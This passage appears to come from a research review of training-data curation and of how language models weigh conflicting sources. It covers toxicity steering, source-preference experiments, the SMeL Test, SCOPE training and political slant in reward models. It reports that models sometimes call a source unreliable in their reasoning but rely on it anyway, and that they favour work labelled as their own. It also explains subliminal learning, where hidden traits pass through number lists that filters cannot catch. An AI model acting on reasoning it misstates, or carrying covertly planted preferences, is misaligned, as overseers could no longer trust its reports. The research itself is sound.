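| 10% from 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean only | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% from 4chan | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

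When more than 10% of the training data came from 4chan, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below the level for training on clean text alone. Li and colleagues warn that the best share of 4chan data will differ for other models.

Their explanation is that a model has fewer internal directions than concepts, so concepts have to overlap. If v_i is the direction for concept i, the researchers define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

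E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j ≠ i

A value of 0 means that the concept has its own direction, and 1 means that it shares its direction completely with other concepts. In a model with four dimensions for twelve patterns, a pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank as the pattern became more common. If toxicity is rare in the corpus, its direction may overlap with that of a harmless concept, and steering the model away from toxicity would then damage the harmless concept too.

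O'Brien and colleagues discuss this result because it seems to contradict their own. They suggest that exposure to bad text helps with propensities that don't require precise knowledge, such as rudeness or going along with harmful requests, while filtering works for specific facts because those come from a small number of documents. This hypothesis is useful for curators. A particular false claim is more like a fact, and a model gains nothing from training on it repeatedly. Recognising false claims in general is a broader skill that probably needs examples. Similarly, the truth signal in Ravfogel and colleagues' small model failed to appear when every statement in the corpus was true.

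The best training examples may be articles that quote a false claim and explain what is wrong with it. A crude detector could easily remove these along with articles that make the claim, since both contain the same sentences. Removing them would be a serious mistake, because chatbots in the earlier audits did worst on propaganda that nobody had rebutted.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

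Screening a document for what it says assumes that a model can learn only what is visible in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an exception that they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

1. Tell a model that it loves a certain animal, such as cats, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
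2. Throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without telling it about the animal.
4. Ask the copy to name its favourite animal.

The copy often named the first model's favourite animal, although the lists contained no mention of cats for a filter to find. If preferences can pass between models this way, a slant might too, and a developer who trains a model on another model's output could transfer the slant without any sign of it in the data.

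But Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on how the fine-tuning works. The earlier experiments with open models used LoRA, a cheap method that leaves a model's original matrix of parameters W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here A and B are thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits its complexity. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and weak at very low and high ranks. It disappeared when the researchers adjusted all of the model's parameters instead.

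The effect also depended on the system prompt. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves after training on lists from a copy that favored them. The original model mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time.

| Prompt in fine-tuning | Prompt in the test | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" | "You are Qwen" | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| "You are Qwen" | None | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
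| "You are ChatGPT" | "You are ChatGPT" | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | "You are Qwen" | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The model seems to have attached the preference to words that appeared in every fine-tuning example. When Nief and colleagues switched off the correction only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect went away. Some traits, including a love of dolphins, never transferred, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

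This is fairly reassuring for pretraining, because pretraining adjusts every parameter and uses text from millions of authors. It is less reassuring for later training, where LoRA is common and developers often use text from a single model. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it isn't clear whether the same limits apply there. A curator can't find a hidden preference by inspecting number lists, but can record which model produced them and what instructions it was given.

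### Keeping, labelling, reweighting and rewriting

A curator can give a suspicious document less weight instead of deleting it. In the example with a billion documents, the 58.5 million flagged ones could stay in the corpus on those terms.

| Treatment of flagged documents | False share of the training weight | Sound text kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 1.00% | 100% |
| Quarter weight | 0.34% | 96% |
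| Removal | 0.11% | 95% |

On average, reweighting works less well than removal here. It keeps about one percentage point more of the sound text but leaves three times as much weight on false text. It is more useful in the subjects where the detector makes most of its mistakes. If a detector wrongly flags every honest page about a rare disease, removal leaves the model with none of them, while keeping them at a quarter of their weight may be enough for it to learn something. The curator can also change the weights later if the documents have been kept.

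Labeling keeps every document in training at full weight and relies on the model to use the warnings. Notices that a document was false did little to stop Slocum and colleagues' models from treating plausible claims as true. Toxicity labels have worked somewhat better. Li and colleagues compared their method with one that attaches a toxicity score to each piece of training text, then prompts the trained model for text with a score of zero. The labeling method cut toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 on the ToxiGen prompts, but only from 31.2 to 28.3 on the other set of prompts. A request for polite text tells the model which kind of writing to imitate, but someone asking a factual question usually doesn't know which label the answer needs.

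Rewriting documents is the most ambitious option, and its risks depend on whether the rewriting model changes a text's form or its claims. Godey and colleagues changed the form on a small scale when they used a Mistral model to turn Wikipedia articles mentioning cheese into 46,892 questions and answers. The model only had to restate the article it was given. Errors in the article would survive, and the model could add a few of its own, but anyone could check the result against the original.

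To correct the claims, the model must identify which ones are wrong, which again means judging new claims by an old corpus. In June 2025, Elon Musk wrote on X that his company xAI would use its Grok model to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. That October, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. Grokipedia's existence doesn't show whether xAI also rewrote its training corpus, or whether a model trained on the rewritten corpus was more accurate.

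A plan like this could make errors more harmful even if it made them rarer. Suppose seven pages correctly say a bridge opened in 1932 and three say 1931. A model trained on them will usually give the right year, and a curator can see that the sources disagree. If the rewriting model wrongly changes the date to 1931, all ten pages will give that year. Separate authors' mistakes will have been replaced by one consistent mistake, the kind that Krestnikov's small models learned as easily as the truth. Comparing sources would no longer help, because all the pages would agree. A curator who rewrites text should therefore keep the original pages and a record of every changed claim, so that wrong changes can be reversed when better evidence is available.

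## How trained models weigh the sources they are shown

Nobody screens the pages that a chatbot finds when it searches the web, so the model has to weigh them as it answers. When two pages disagree, the model can choose between them by identifying the more reliable source and giving it more weight. Many models are much better at identifying the more reliable source than at letting that affect their answers.

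### Measuring a preference apart from the claim

A model that chooses a government registry's claim over a forum user's may do so because the claim itself is more plausible. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, ruled this out by using invented facts. They took fictional people, buildings, organisations and events, and altered one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. One table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986, and the other as 14 August 1987. The models could not have learned the answers in training, and when the tables had no sources, they chose the altered detail about half the time. The sources were also fictional, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505.

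The researchers asked each question with and without the sources, and calculated

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

where A is the answer that one of the sources supports. They also showed the tables in both orders, because many models favour a table for its position. Suppose a model leans towards the second table. Without names, it gives the registry's date a probability of 0.40 when the registry's table comes first and 0.60 when it comes second. If naming the sources raises these figures to 0.55 and 0.75, the preference for the registry is 0.15, and the effect of position has cancelled out.

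### Institutions ahead of individuals

The 13 open models in the study had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Their combined ranking put government agencies first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual.

All 13 models also favoured a table with any source over one without. For Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest, having a source mattered more than the kind of source. Attributing an answer to a government agency raised its probability by 29.6 percentage points when the other table had no source, but by only 3.4 points when the other table came from a social media user.

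The models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without showing them any tables. In 139 of 195 combinations of a model and a pair of source types, the stated preference was in the same direction as the one in the model's answers, but stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, sided with younger people when answering questions but rated older people as more credible. Asking a model which sources it trusts is therefore an unreliable way to predict which ones it will side with.

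When two tables disagree and neither has a source, the right response is to say that the question can't be answered. When researchers included this option in one experiment, eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%. Naming the sources made little difference to most models, though it should have given them more reason to choose an answer. Qwen2.5 14B's probability of abstaining rose from 46% to 56%.

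### What happens when a claim appears twice

A social media user's claim should become somewhat more probable if a second user independently agrees, but its probability should not change if the first user merely posts it again. Likewise, the forums that copied one page in the earlier example counted as a single source.

Schuster and colleagues tested both situations, using a government source on one side and social media users on the other.

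| How the users' claim appeared | Average change in source preference, percentage points | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.0 | User |
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 | Users |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 | Government |

Showing one user's table twice reversed the ranking in every model. Attributing the second copy to a different user added only about four points, so most of the apparent majority effect came from repetition. When two users' names appeared above a single table, the models still favoured the government source. They may not have processed the second name, but they responded much more to repeated text than to the number of users named as its source.

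Instructing models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning one small model worked better.

A program could easily have deleted the exact copies in this experiment. Copies on the web are harder to remove, because tools that look for shared wording miss light paraphrases. A search that returns several sites from the Pravda network could therefore show a model the same claim many times under different names.

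People are also more likely to believe statements they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) cautions that most studies of people don't check whether repetition raises only belief or also other ratings, such as liking. The same doubt applies to models, since a change in a model's answer doesn't show why repetition caused it.

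### Real newspapers, journals and shops

Testing what a model has learned about sources such as the BBC or Amazon requires using their real names. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with real source names, including GPT-4.1 mini, Phi-4 and several small Llama and Qwen models. They showed each model two versions of a news story or research paper that had the same meaning but different sources, and asked it to choose the better one. They also tested how models choose between online shops.

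The larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank sources similarly. Training after pretraining also affected these preferences. Two models built from the same version of Llama, one fine-tuned by Meta and the other by DeepSeek, had markedly different preferences.

The preferences also depended on the subject. Models chose papers from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medicine but only 19% for computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. This is more sensible than one fixed ranking, because a source's expertise varies by field.

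Other preferences were harder to justify. GPT-4.1 nano favoured Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons that used its name, but in only 53% of those that used its X handle, @apfactcheck. A model that relies on how a name looks could also favour an impostor with a convincing name. Some models treated a source differently when its age was given as a founding year instead of a number of years. Several also favoured accounts with fewer followers in some tests, so the popularity effect in Schuster and colleagues' study may not hold for every model and setting.

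Khan and colleagues compared how sources and content influence models' choices, using news coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that sorts outlets into left, centre and right. For each event, a model chose one of three articles, one from each group. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, many of the choices followed the names. Right-leaning articles were chosen more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

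This shows that the names affected the choices, but it doesn't show which outlets are more accurate. It also complicates tests of political bias, because a model that seems to favour one side's arguments may be responding partly to that side's newspapers.

Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets, and sometimes strengthened it. More specific instructions worked better in a test with Amazon sellers, where GPT-4.1 nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. It may be easier to get a model to give weight to a factor named in the prompt than to get it to stop using one it has learned.

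Labels can also affect how models grade work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models gave average scores of 4.92 and 4.91 to work labeled as their own and 4.50 and 4.48 to work labeled as someone else's, and the actual author made almost no difference.

To find where the news preferences came from, Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten training corpora. The counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. The counts don't separate praise from criticism, so the models could still have learned the outlets' reputations from this text.

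### The SMeL Test

Ahdritz and Kleiman's SMeL Test (Synthetic Media Literacy Test) measures whether models act on obvious differences in source quality. GPT-4o wrote the test's documents, which describe fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. Each document came with a web address or other source label, and the prompt included an instruction to ignore untrustworthy sources.

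In the first of three tasks, only an unreliable document answers the question, so the correct response is "I don't know." In the second, a reliable document contradicts an unreliable one. In the third, the model writes a factual summary and should leave out anything found only in the unreliable document. The table shows failure rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction and, in the last two tasks, the reliable one was in the style of *Britannica*.

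| Model | Answered from fan fiction alone | Failed to give *Britannica*'s answer | Used fan fiction in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem before answering, nearly always chose the better of two conflicting sources. But they also nearly always used fan fiction when it was their only source, and o3 put details from it into almost half of its summaries. Larger models within the Gemma and Llama families were not consistently better than smaller ones.

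A model can flag a source as unreliable in its reasoning and still use it in its answer. Gemini's reasoning labeled a fan fiction story as creative writing, to be used only if another source confirmed it. No other source did, but Gemini's draft mentioned grants for local projects, and its final summary named the story's fictional Climate Resilience Grant Program.

Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that models are bad at weighing sources because developers train them on text without source labels, so the models tell sources apart mainly by style. In a further experiment that fits this explanation, they paired 413 Reuters articles with articles on the same subjects from unreliable websites, and inserted conflicting details such as the colour of someone's shirt. These articles resembled each other more than an encyclopedia entry resembles fan fiction, and the models did worse. GPT-4o's failure rate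 rose from an average of 20.3% on the synthetic documents to 28.8%, and Gemini's rose from 9.3% to 24.0%.

But missing labels in training can't be the whole explanation, because the models could identify the better sources. Gemini answered "I don't know" to 22% of the questions about the news articles. When asked to explain, it typically said that the Reuters article was more trustworthy, yet it didn't give Reuters' answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman also think that models have trouble ignoring text in their context, regardless of what they have learned about its source. The order of the documents can matter too. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the earlier document, while GPT-4o often favoured the later one.

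*The Synthetic Web* (2026), which tests models on a collection of artificial websites, is easier than ordinary research in one respect. It mostly compares good sites with bad ones, while many sites on the real web are only moderately credible. In pilot runs, models struggled to distinguish moderately credible sites from good and bad ones, and the main experiments left the moderate sites out.

### Newer models and track records

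No SMeL Test scores appear to have been published for models released in 2026, but other experiments measure similar abilities. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 fictional scenarios. In the main test, two observers disagree. Later checks have confirmed seven of one observer's eight earlier reports and four of the other's. The researchers asked each model which observer had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which answer it supported. They then swapped the observers' records.

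They didn't define a correct answer. But if the records are taken at face value and everything else is equal, an observer who is right seven times in eight gives odds of 7 to 1, while one who is right half the time gives no information. The best choice is always the answer from the observer with the better record, so swapping the records should reverse the choice every time, a change of 100 percentage points.

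The other columns in the table come from a separate experiment that added reports in stages. First the same report appeared again, then a second person passed it on, and finally the second person based their report on separate evidence. A negative number means choices shifted in the opposite direction.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of repeating a report (points) | Effect of a second speaker (points) | Effect of separate evidence (points) |
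|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

All five models nearly always identified the better record, but how much they used it ranged from zero to the full 100 points. GPT-5.4 almost ignored the records, although it responded strongly to separate evidence.

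Repetition had less effect on all five models than separate evidence did, unlike in Schuster and colleagues' older models. Newer models may be better at discounting repetition, but the prompts also helped by identifying which reports came from the same evidence, information that web pages rarely include.

Evidence is mixed on whether repetition sways research agents, which search the web and write reports. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents favoured evidence they had seen early or repeatedly. But Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, found that adding more misleading documents after the first had little influence on whether agents adopted a false conclusion. The source's apparent authority and writing style mattered more. In *DRNOISE* (2026), misleading evidence cut the accuracy of a research agent based on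 GPT-5.4 by 48 percentage points.

Clearer instructions helped some models use what they already knew. In Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points when Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts just before the question. It rose to 64.4 points when they also organised the facts by source and added a rule for weighing evidence. The same changes barely affected how the smaller Qwen3.5-9B used the records.

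### Statistics that only look rigorous

A source can also seem reliable because it writes like an expert. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates. In one case, an analyst claimed that a company kept 49% of its customers, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. With a sample of 2,400 customers, the interval should be about

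2 × 1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 2,400) = 0.04

or four percentage points wide, not 0.06.

All six models nearly always detected impossible statistics when they reviewed the claim by itself. In the discussion, however, impossible statistics were nearly as persuasive as valid ones. A source's influence was measured from 0, where the model's estimate matched the average of the opposing sources, to 1, where it matched the dissenting source. The dissenting source's influence on Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 0.48 and 0.58. Some of this similarity comes from a marketing example whose error most models missed even in isolation. But models sometimes detected an error and relied on the source anyway. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called an interval suspicious in its reasoning but still gave the analyst significant weight.

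Asking the models to check the statistics reduced their trust in valid statistics as well as impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, but that seems too strong for Opus 4.5, whose score fell by 0.24 with impossible statistics and by only 0.05 with valid ones.

### Whether a human-like ranking shows good judgement

Schuster and colleagues' experiments can't show that models' ranking of government agencies above anonymous social media users reflects reliability, because the facts were invented and neither kind of source was right more often. The researchers think models learn the ranking from human attitudes in their training text. If so, it reflects reputation, which may not match accuracy. The ranking is probably still a sensible default for many questions.

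A source's type or popularity can be a poor guide to its reliability. In a country with a censored press, a model that ranks government sources highest would favour an official account of a flood over a resident's accurate post about the dead. Schuster and colleagues warn that outside interests can capture institutions, and that marginalised people can be more credible than the official view. Favouring popular sources has a similar problem, since the gossip sites in Google's Knowledge-Based Trust study were popular but had low trust scores.

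Cases where reputation and accuracy conflict would provide better evidence of judgement. For example, a government agency with four correct reports out of eight could contradict a social media user with seven correct out of eight. Schuster and colleagues varied the type of source but gave no track records, while Zhang and colleagues varied the track records but didn't set them against reputation. GPT-6 Sol might do well on such a test, since it followed the records so completely in the simpler one. But a web page seldom comes with a list of its publisher's past errors, and without one, a model has to rely more on names and writing style, which a manipulator can imitate.

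## What training a source preference does to bias and manipulation

Without special training, a model learns a rough ranking of sources from its corpus but may stop following it when a claim appears twice. Developers can instead train the preference they want, which can make the model harder to fool with many copies of a false claim. But whoever chooses the preferred sources gains influence over the model's answers, and manipulators have more reason to target those sources.

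### Ways to build in a preference

The simplest method changes only which documents the model receives. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave each type of source a weight and ranked documents by

score = similarity to the question × source weight

Suppose a forum post has a similarity of 0.8 and a hospital's page 0.6. If forums have a weight of 0.5 and hospitals 0.9, multiplying similarity by weight gives the post 0.40 and the page 0.54, so the hospital comes first. On 120 health documents, this method raised the share of suitable documents among the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72. The collection is tiny, and the test assumed that metadata correctly identified the weak sources, and a forger would try to prevent that.

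*CrEst* (2025) estimates credibility from how well the retrieved documents agree with each other, so nobody has to choose weights. The paper states that this can fail when most of the documents are unreliable. A coordinated majority could exploit *CrEst* in the same way as the truth-discovery methods.

A developer can also fine-tune the model on documents that contradict each other, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Some research agents already earn rewards for their citations, but these rewards don't measure whether the cited source is reliable. The citation reward in *DR Tulu* (2025) checks that a citation points to a real retrieved passage and that the passage supports the claim, so an agent could earn the full reward by citing a propaganda page that states the claim. *SOAR* (2026) rewards an agent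 when the source it declares matches the evidence it used, which makes its answers easier to trace but not more accurate.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) comes closer to rewarding approved sources. Its model searches for the paper that a published passage cites and earns a reward only for picking that paper. Authors can cite a paper for poor reasons, such as its fame, and the model would learn those habits too.

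Even a small bonus for citing approved sources could change which claims a model accepts. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and citing an approved source adds 0.2. If the approved source is right with probability p and its rival with probability 1 − p, following the approved source earns p + 0.2 on average, and following the rival earns 1 − p. Following the approved source scores higher whenever p is above 0.4, so training would favour its claims even when p is between 0.4 and 0.5 and they are probably false.

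### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues used fine-tuning to stop repetition from overturning a model's source preferences. They made two copies of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. One copy, the teacher, stayed fixed and saw two conflicting tables. The other, the student, saw the same tables, sometimes with one of them repeated. Training minimised

0.2 × D(no repetition) + 0.8 × D(repetition)

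where D measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from those the teacher gave without repetition. The first term preserves the original preferences, and the second penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice. A final 200 steps used the first term alone.

The training examples attributed the tables to newspapers and private individuals, while the test attributed them to government agencies and social media users. The researchers also prompted the model to consider credibility. The figures below are in percentage points, averaged over seven training runs.

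| Sources in conflict | Preference for government, before → after | Effect of repetition, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no named source | 29.6 → 21.5 | 45.9 → 9.55 |
| Government against social media user | 3.4 → 9.1 | 33.2 → 7.2 |

In the first comparison, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. In the second, the model's preference for the government nearly tripled, although the aim was to leave preferences unchanged. The prompt may explain some of that increase.

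The method copies the teacher's ranking whether or not it is justified. Schuster and colleagues accept this because they think no ranking would suit every context. They also argue against deleting duplicates from real collections without regard to the source. Their test does not show whether the trained model would still give extra weight to two witnesses who agree independently and in their own words. A model that ignored such agreement would be harder to manipulate but worse at weighing evidence.

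### Training a model to use good hints and reject bad ones

A model could also resist manipulation by distrusting everything it reads, but that would make it useless for research. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) designed a method called SCOPE to avoid this. They wrote four versions of each of 1,000 test questions: one with no added text, one with a hint towards a wrong answer, one with a hint towards the right answer, and one with irrelevant text. The hints looked like retrieved documents, forum replies, lecture notes and other sources. Misleading hints overturned 10.5% of GPT-5.5's otherwise correct answers, 12.0% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 24.6% of Claude Opus 4.7's.

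SCOPE uses a separate set of questions that a model answers correctly alone but gets wrong after a misleading hint. It pairs the correct response with the wrong one and trains the model to prefer the correct one in all four versions, equally often. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(β[log(P(correct)/P₀(correct)) − log(P(wrong)/P₀(wrong))])

P is the probability that the model now gives a response, P₀ is that probability before training, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the correct response gains probability relative to the wrong one.

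The results for Llama 3.2 3B show why the balance between versions matters.

| Treatment | Correct, no hint | Correct, misleading hint | Correct, right hint | Right answers overturned by misleading hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 31.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 21.6% |
| Training on misleading hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 23.3% |
| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 20.6% |

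After training on misleading hints alone, the model did worse with a correct hint than with none. This did not happen in Qwen3-4B, where SCOPE cut the rate of overturned answers from 35.0% to 16.3%. A simple warning gave much of the same protection in both models but slightly lowered accuracy when the hint was correct. Each method had only one training run per model, so small differences between methods mean little.

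SCOPE is better evidence about avoiding blanket distrust than about judging sources. The trained models still benefited from correct hints, so they had not simply learned to ignore them. But because the preferred response is the same in every version, a model can do well by solving the problem itself, as it can with much of the mathematics and science in this test. It can't work out for itself whether a minister resigned this morning when two newspapers disagree.

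### The case for training a preference

The argument for training a model to prefer reliable sources rests on four premises:

1. Some sources are more reliable than others.
2. Someone can measure the difference.
3. A source's past reliability predicts whether its next claim is true.
4. A trained model will use that information when it answers.

One objection to rating whole sources is that a source's reliability can vary greatly between subjects, as when a medical journal publishes an essay on economics. A curator can rate each source separately for each subject, but each rating then rests on less evidence, and the evidence was already thin in Google's Knowledge-Based Trust data.

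Measuring reliability takes many checks. If an outlet is right 90% of the time and a checker samples n of its claims, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

If an outlet is right 90% of the time, checking ten of its claims gives an accuracy estimate with a standard error of 9.5 percentage points, too large to distinguish it from an outlet that is right 80% of the time. With 100 claims, the standard error is three points. Raters can save work by looking at editorial practices instead, such as whether an outlet publishes corrections, but an outlet that looks careful may still be wrong. Checking claims from a random sample of outlets, as with a trusted set, would show how well those practices predict accuracy. That is feasible for a few hundred major outlets, but probably not for millions of websites.

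Predicting the next claim is harder, because a source's errors may not be spread evenly. Suppose a newspaper is right about 96% of ordinary claims but only 20% of claims that affect its owner, and those make up one claim in a hundred. Its overall accuracy is

0.99 × 96% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 95%

A model that relies on this figure will trust the paper most confidently where the paper is usually wrong. Defenders of source ratings can answer that the rating is still right about the other 99 claims, and that a model could give the paper less weight when its owner has an interest. That adjustment requires ownership records and doesn't help with undisclosed interests.

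The SMeL Test showed that models often identify a better source and then ignore it, which is an objection to the last premise. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning made one small model apply its preferences more consistently, which partly answers the objection. But a developer can overdo this training and produce a model that accepts anything from a preferred source.

The case is fairly strong for routine facts from well-studied sources. It is weakest on whether a source's past reliability predicts that its next claim will be true, because a manipulator can build up a good record and then use it to make a false claim believable.

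### How accurately models rate news outlets

Using a language model to rate sources would be much cheaper than paying experts. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) tested this idea, and a later version covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models could rate most of the outlets, but their ratings favoured liberal ones. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) cites Yang and Menczer's finding that ChatGPT's ratings correlated with experts' ratings at 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Such ratings are useful for a first pass, but training a model on them would also train it on many ratings that experts disagree with.

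*Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared reliability ratings from Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 with NewsGuard's. When the models disagreed with NewsGuard, they tended to rate right-leaning outlets as unreliable and centrist or left-leaning ones as reliable. Disagreements unrelated to politics would fall about equally on both sides. All three models are now old, so the size of the slant may have changed.

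NewsGuard's ratings aren't a perfect standard either. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt therefore compared three open models' ratings of 47 outlets with both expert ratings and the surveyed opinions of political camps. This comparison can show whose opinions a model's ratings resemble, but not which opinions are correct.

### Separating real differences from added slant

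A rating system can approve more outlets on one side of politics without being biased, because that side's outlets may be more accurate in a given country and period. A fair test compares how raters treat equally accurate outlets from each side. The table uses invented figures for 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning outlets.

| | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate outlets | 80 | 60 |
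| Share of accurate outlets approved | 95% | 80% |
| Share of inaccurate outlets approved | 20% | 5% |
| Total approved | 80 | 50 |

If the raters made no mistakes, they would approve 80 outlets on the left and 60 on the right, a difference of 20. The difference in their actual approvals is 30, so their mistakes added ten. Forcing equal approval would hide a real difference in accuracy, while accepting the ratings would exaggerate it.

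The test requires a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on the ratings. Checkers could take random factual claims, remove the outlets' names and verify each claim against primary records. Random selection matters because checkers who picked mainly one side's most controversial claims would find more errors on that side even if they judged every claim fairly. Swapping the outlets' names, as Khan and colleagues did, measures how much a name influences a model but doesn't show how much of that influence is justified.

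Even a fair accuracy rating can bias a model that applies it too widely. An outlet may report unemployment figures more accurately than its rivals and also publish opinions on tax policy. The rating is a reason to prefer its figures, but not to adopt those opinions or copy its choice of which stories to leave out.

### Political slant in models trained on facts

Training for truthfulness can also produce a political slant, even when the training data contain almost no politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score answers so that later training can favour the high-scoring ones. They trained Pythia models (160 million to 6.9 billion parameters) to score true statements higher than false ones. The four data sets covered common misconceptions, encyclopedia facts, school science, and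 simple facts written by other models.

The researchers then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of 12 combinations of model size and data set, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The gap was usually bigger in larger models. Three existing reward models, trained on general human preferences, also leaned left.

Fulay and colleagues tested whether political content or writing style in the training data explained the slant. Political examples made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other data sets, and the slant remained after the team removed the ones it found. To test writing style, they trained a very simple model that saw only short runs of words. It reproduced the slant on the data set of facts written by other models, but not on the other three. The cause of most of the slant is still unknown.

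When the study's overall and topic-specific estimates are combined, left-leaning statements about labour unions scored about 0.23 higher than right-leaning ones, while right-leaning statements about the death penalty scored about 0.15 higher. This doesn't fit neatly with the models having simply learned facts that favour left-leaning positions, since we might then expect the gap to depend on how factual each topic is. Whether the death penalty is just depends largely on values, and school science can't settle it. The models may instead have learned that some political statements resemble the kind of text that is usually true. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it could also have made one side's sound more natural.

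This result gives developers a reason to test for political slant after truthfulness training, even when the training data look harmless. However, it comes from small, old reward models and doesn't measure what a chatbot would say.

### Who sets the ratings

A model's developers can see how a rating changes its answers and can correct the rating within days. But some developers have licensing deals with publishers whose work they would be rating. Outsiders rarely see the data behind a commercial model, so users would have trouble finding out if a developer gave its business partners better ratings.

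Rating firms have trained staff and can publish their criteria, but their ratings also have limits. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that read images and text treat news brands, describes Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. It treats a match between a model's ratings and the firm's as agreement with one professional standard, not as proof of accuracy. Developers who train a model on a firm's ratings and then test it on the same ratings would be unable to tell agreement from accuracy.

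Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a public list of sources whose reliability they have often debated, with links to the discussions. Anyone can read the reasons for a rating and challenge it, which is a major advantage over a private list. However, the list covers only sources that editors have argued about, and an organised group can join the discussions to influence the ratings.

Governments have the resources to investigate ownership and foreign funding, and some already restrict propaganda sites. But if governments rated sources, they would be rating the journalists who investigate them. Where the state controls the media, official ratings would add to the slant that censorship has put into the training data.

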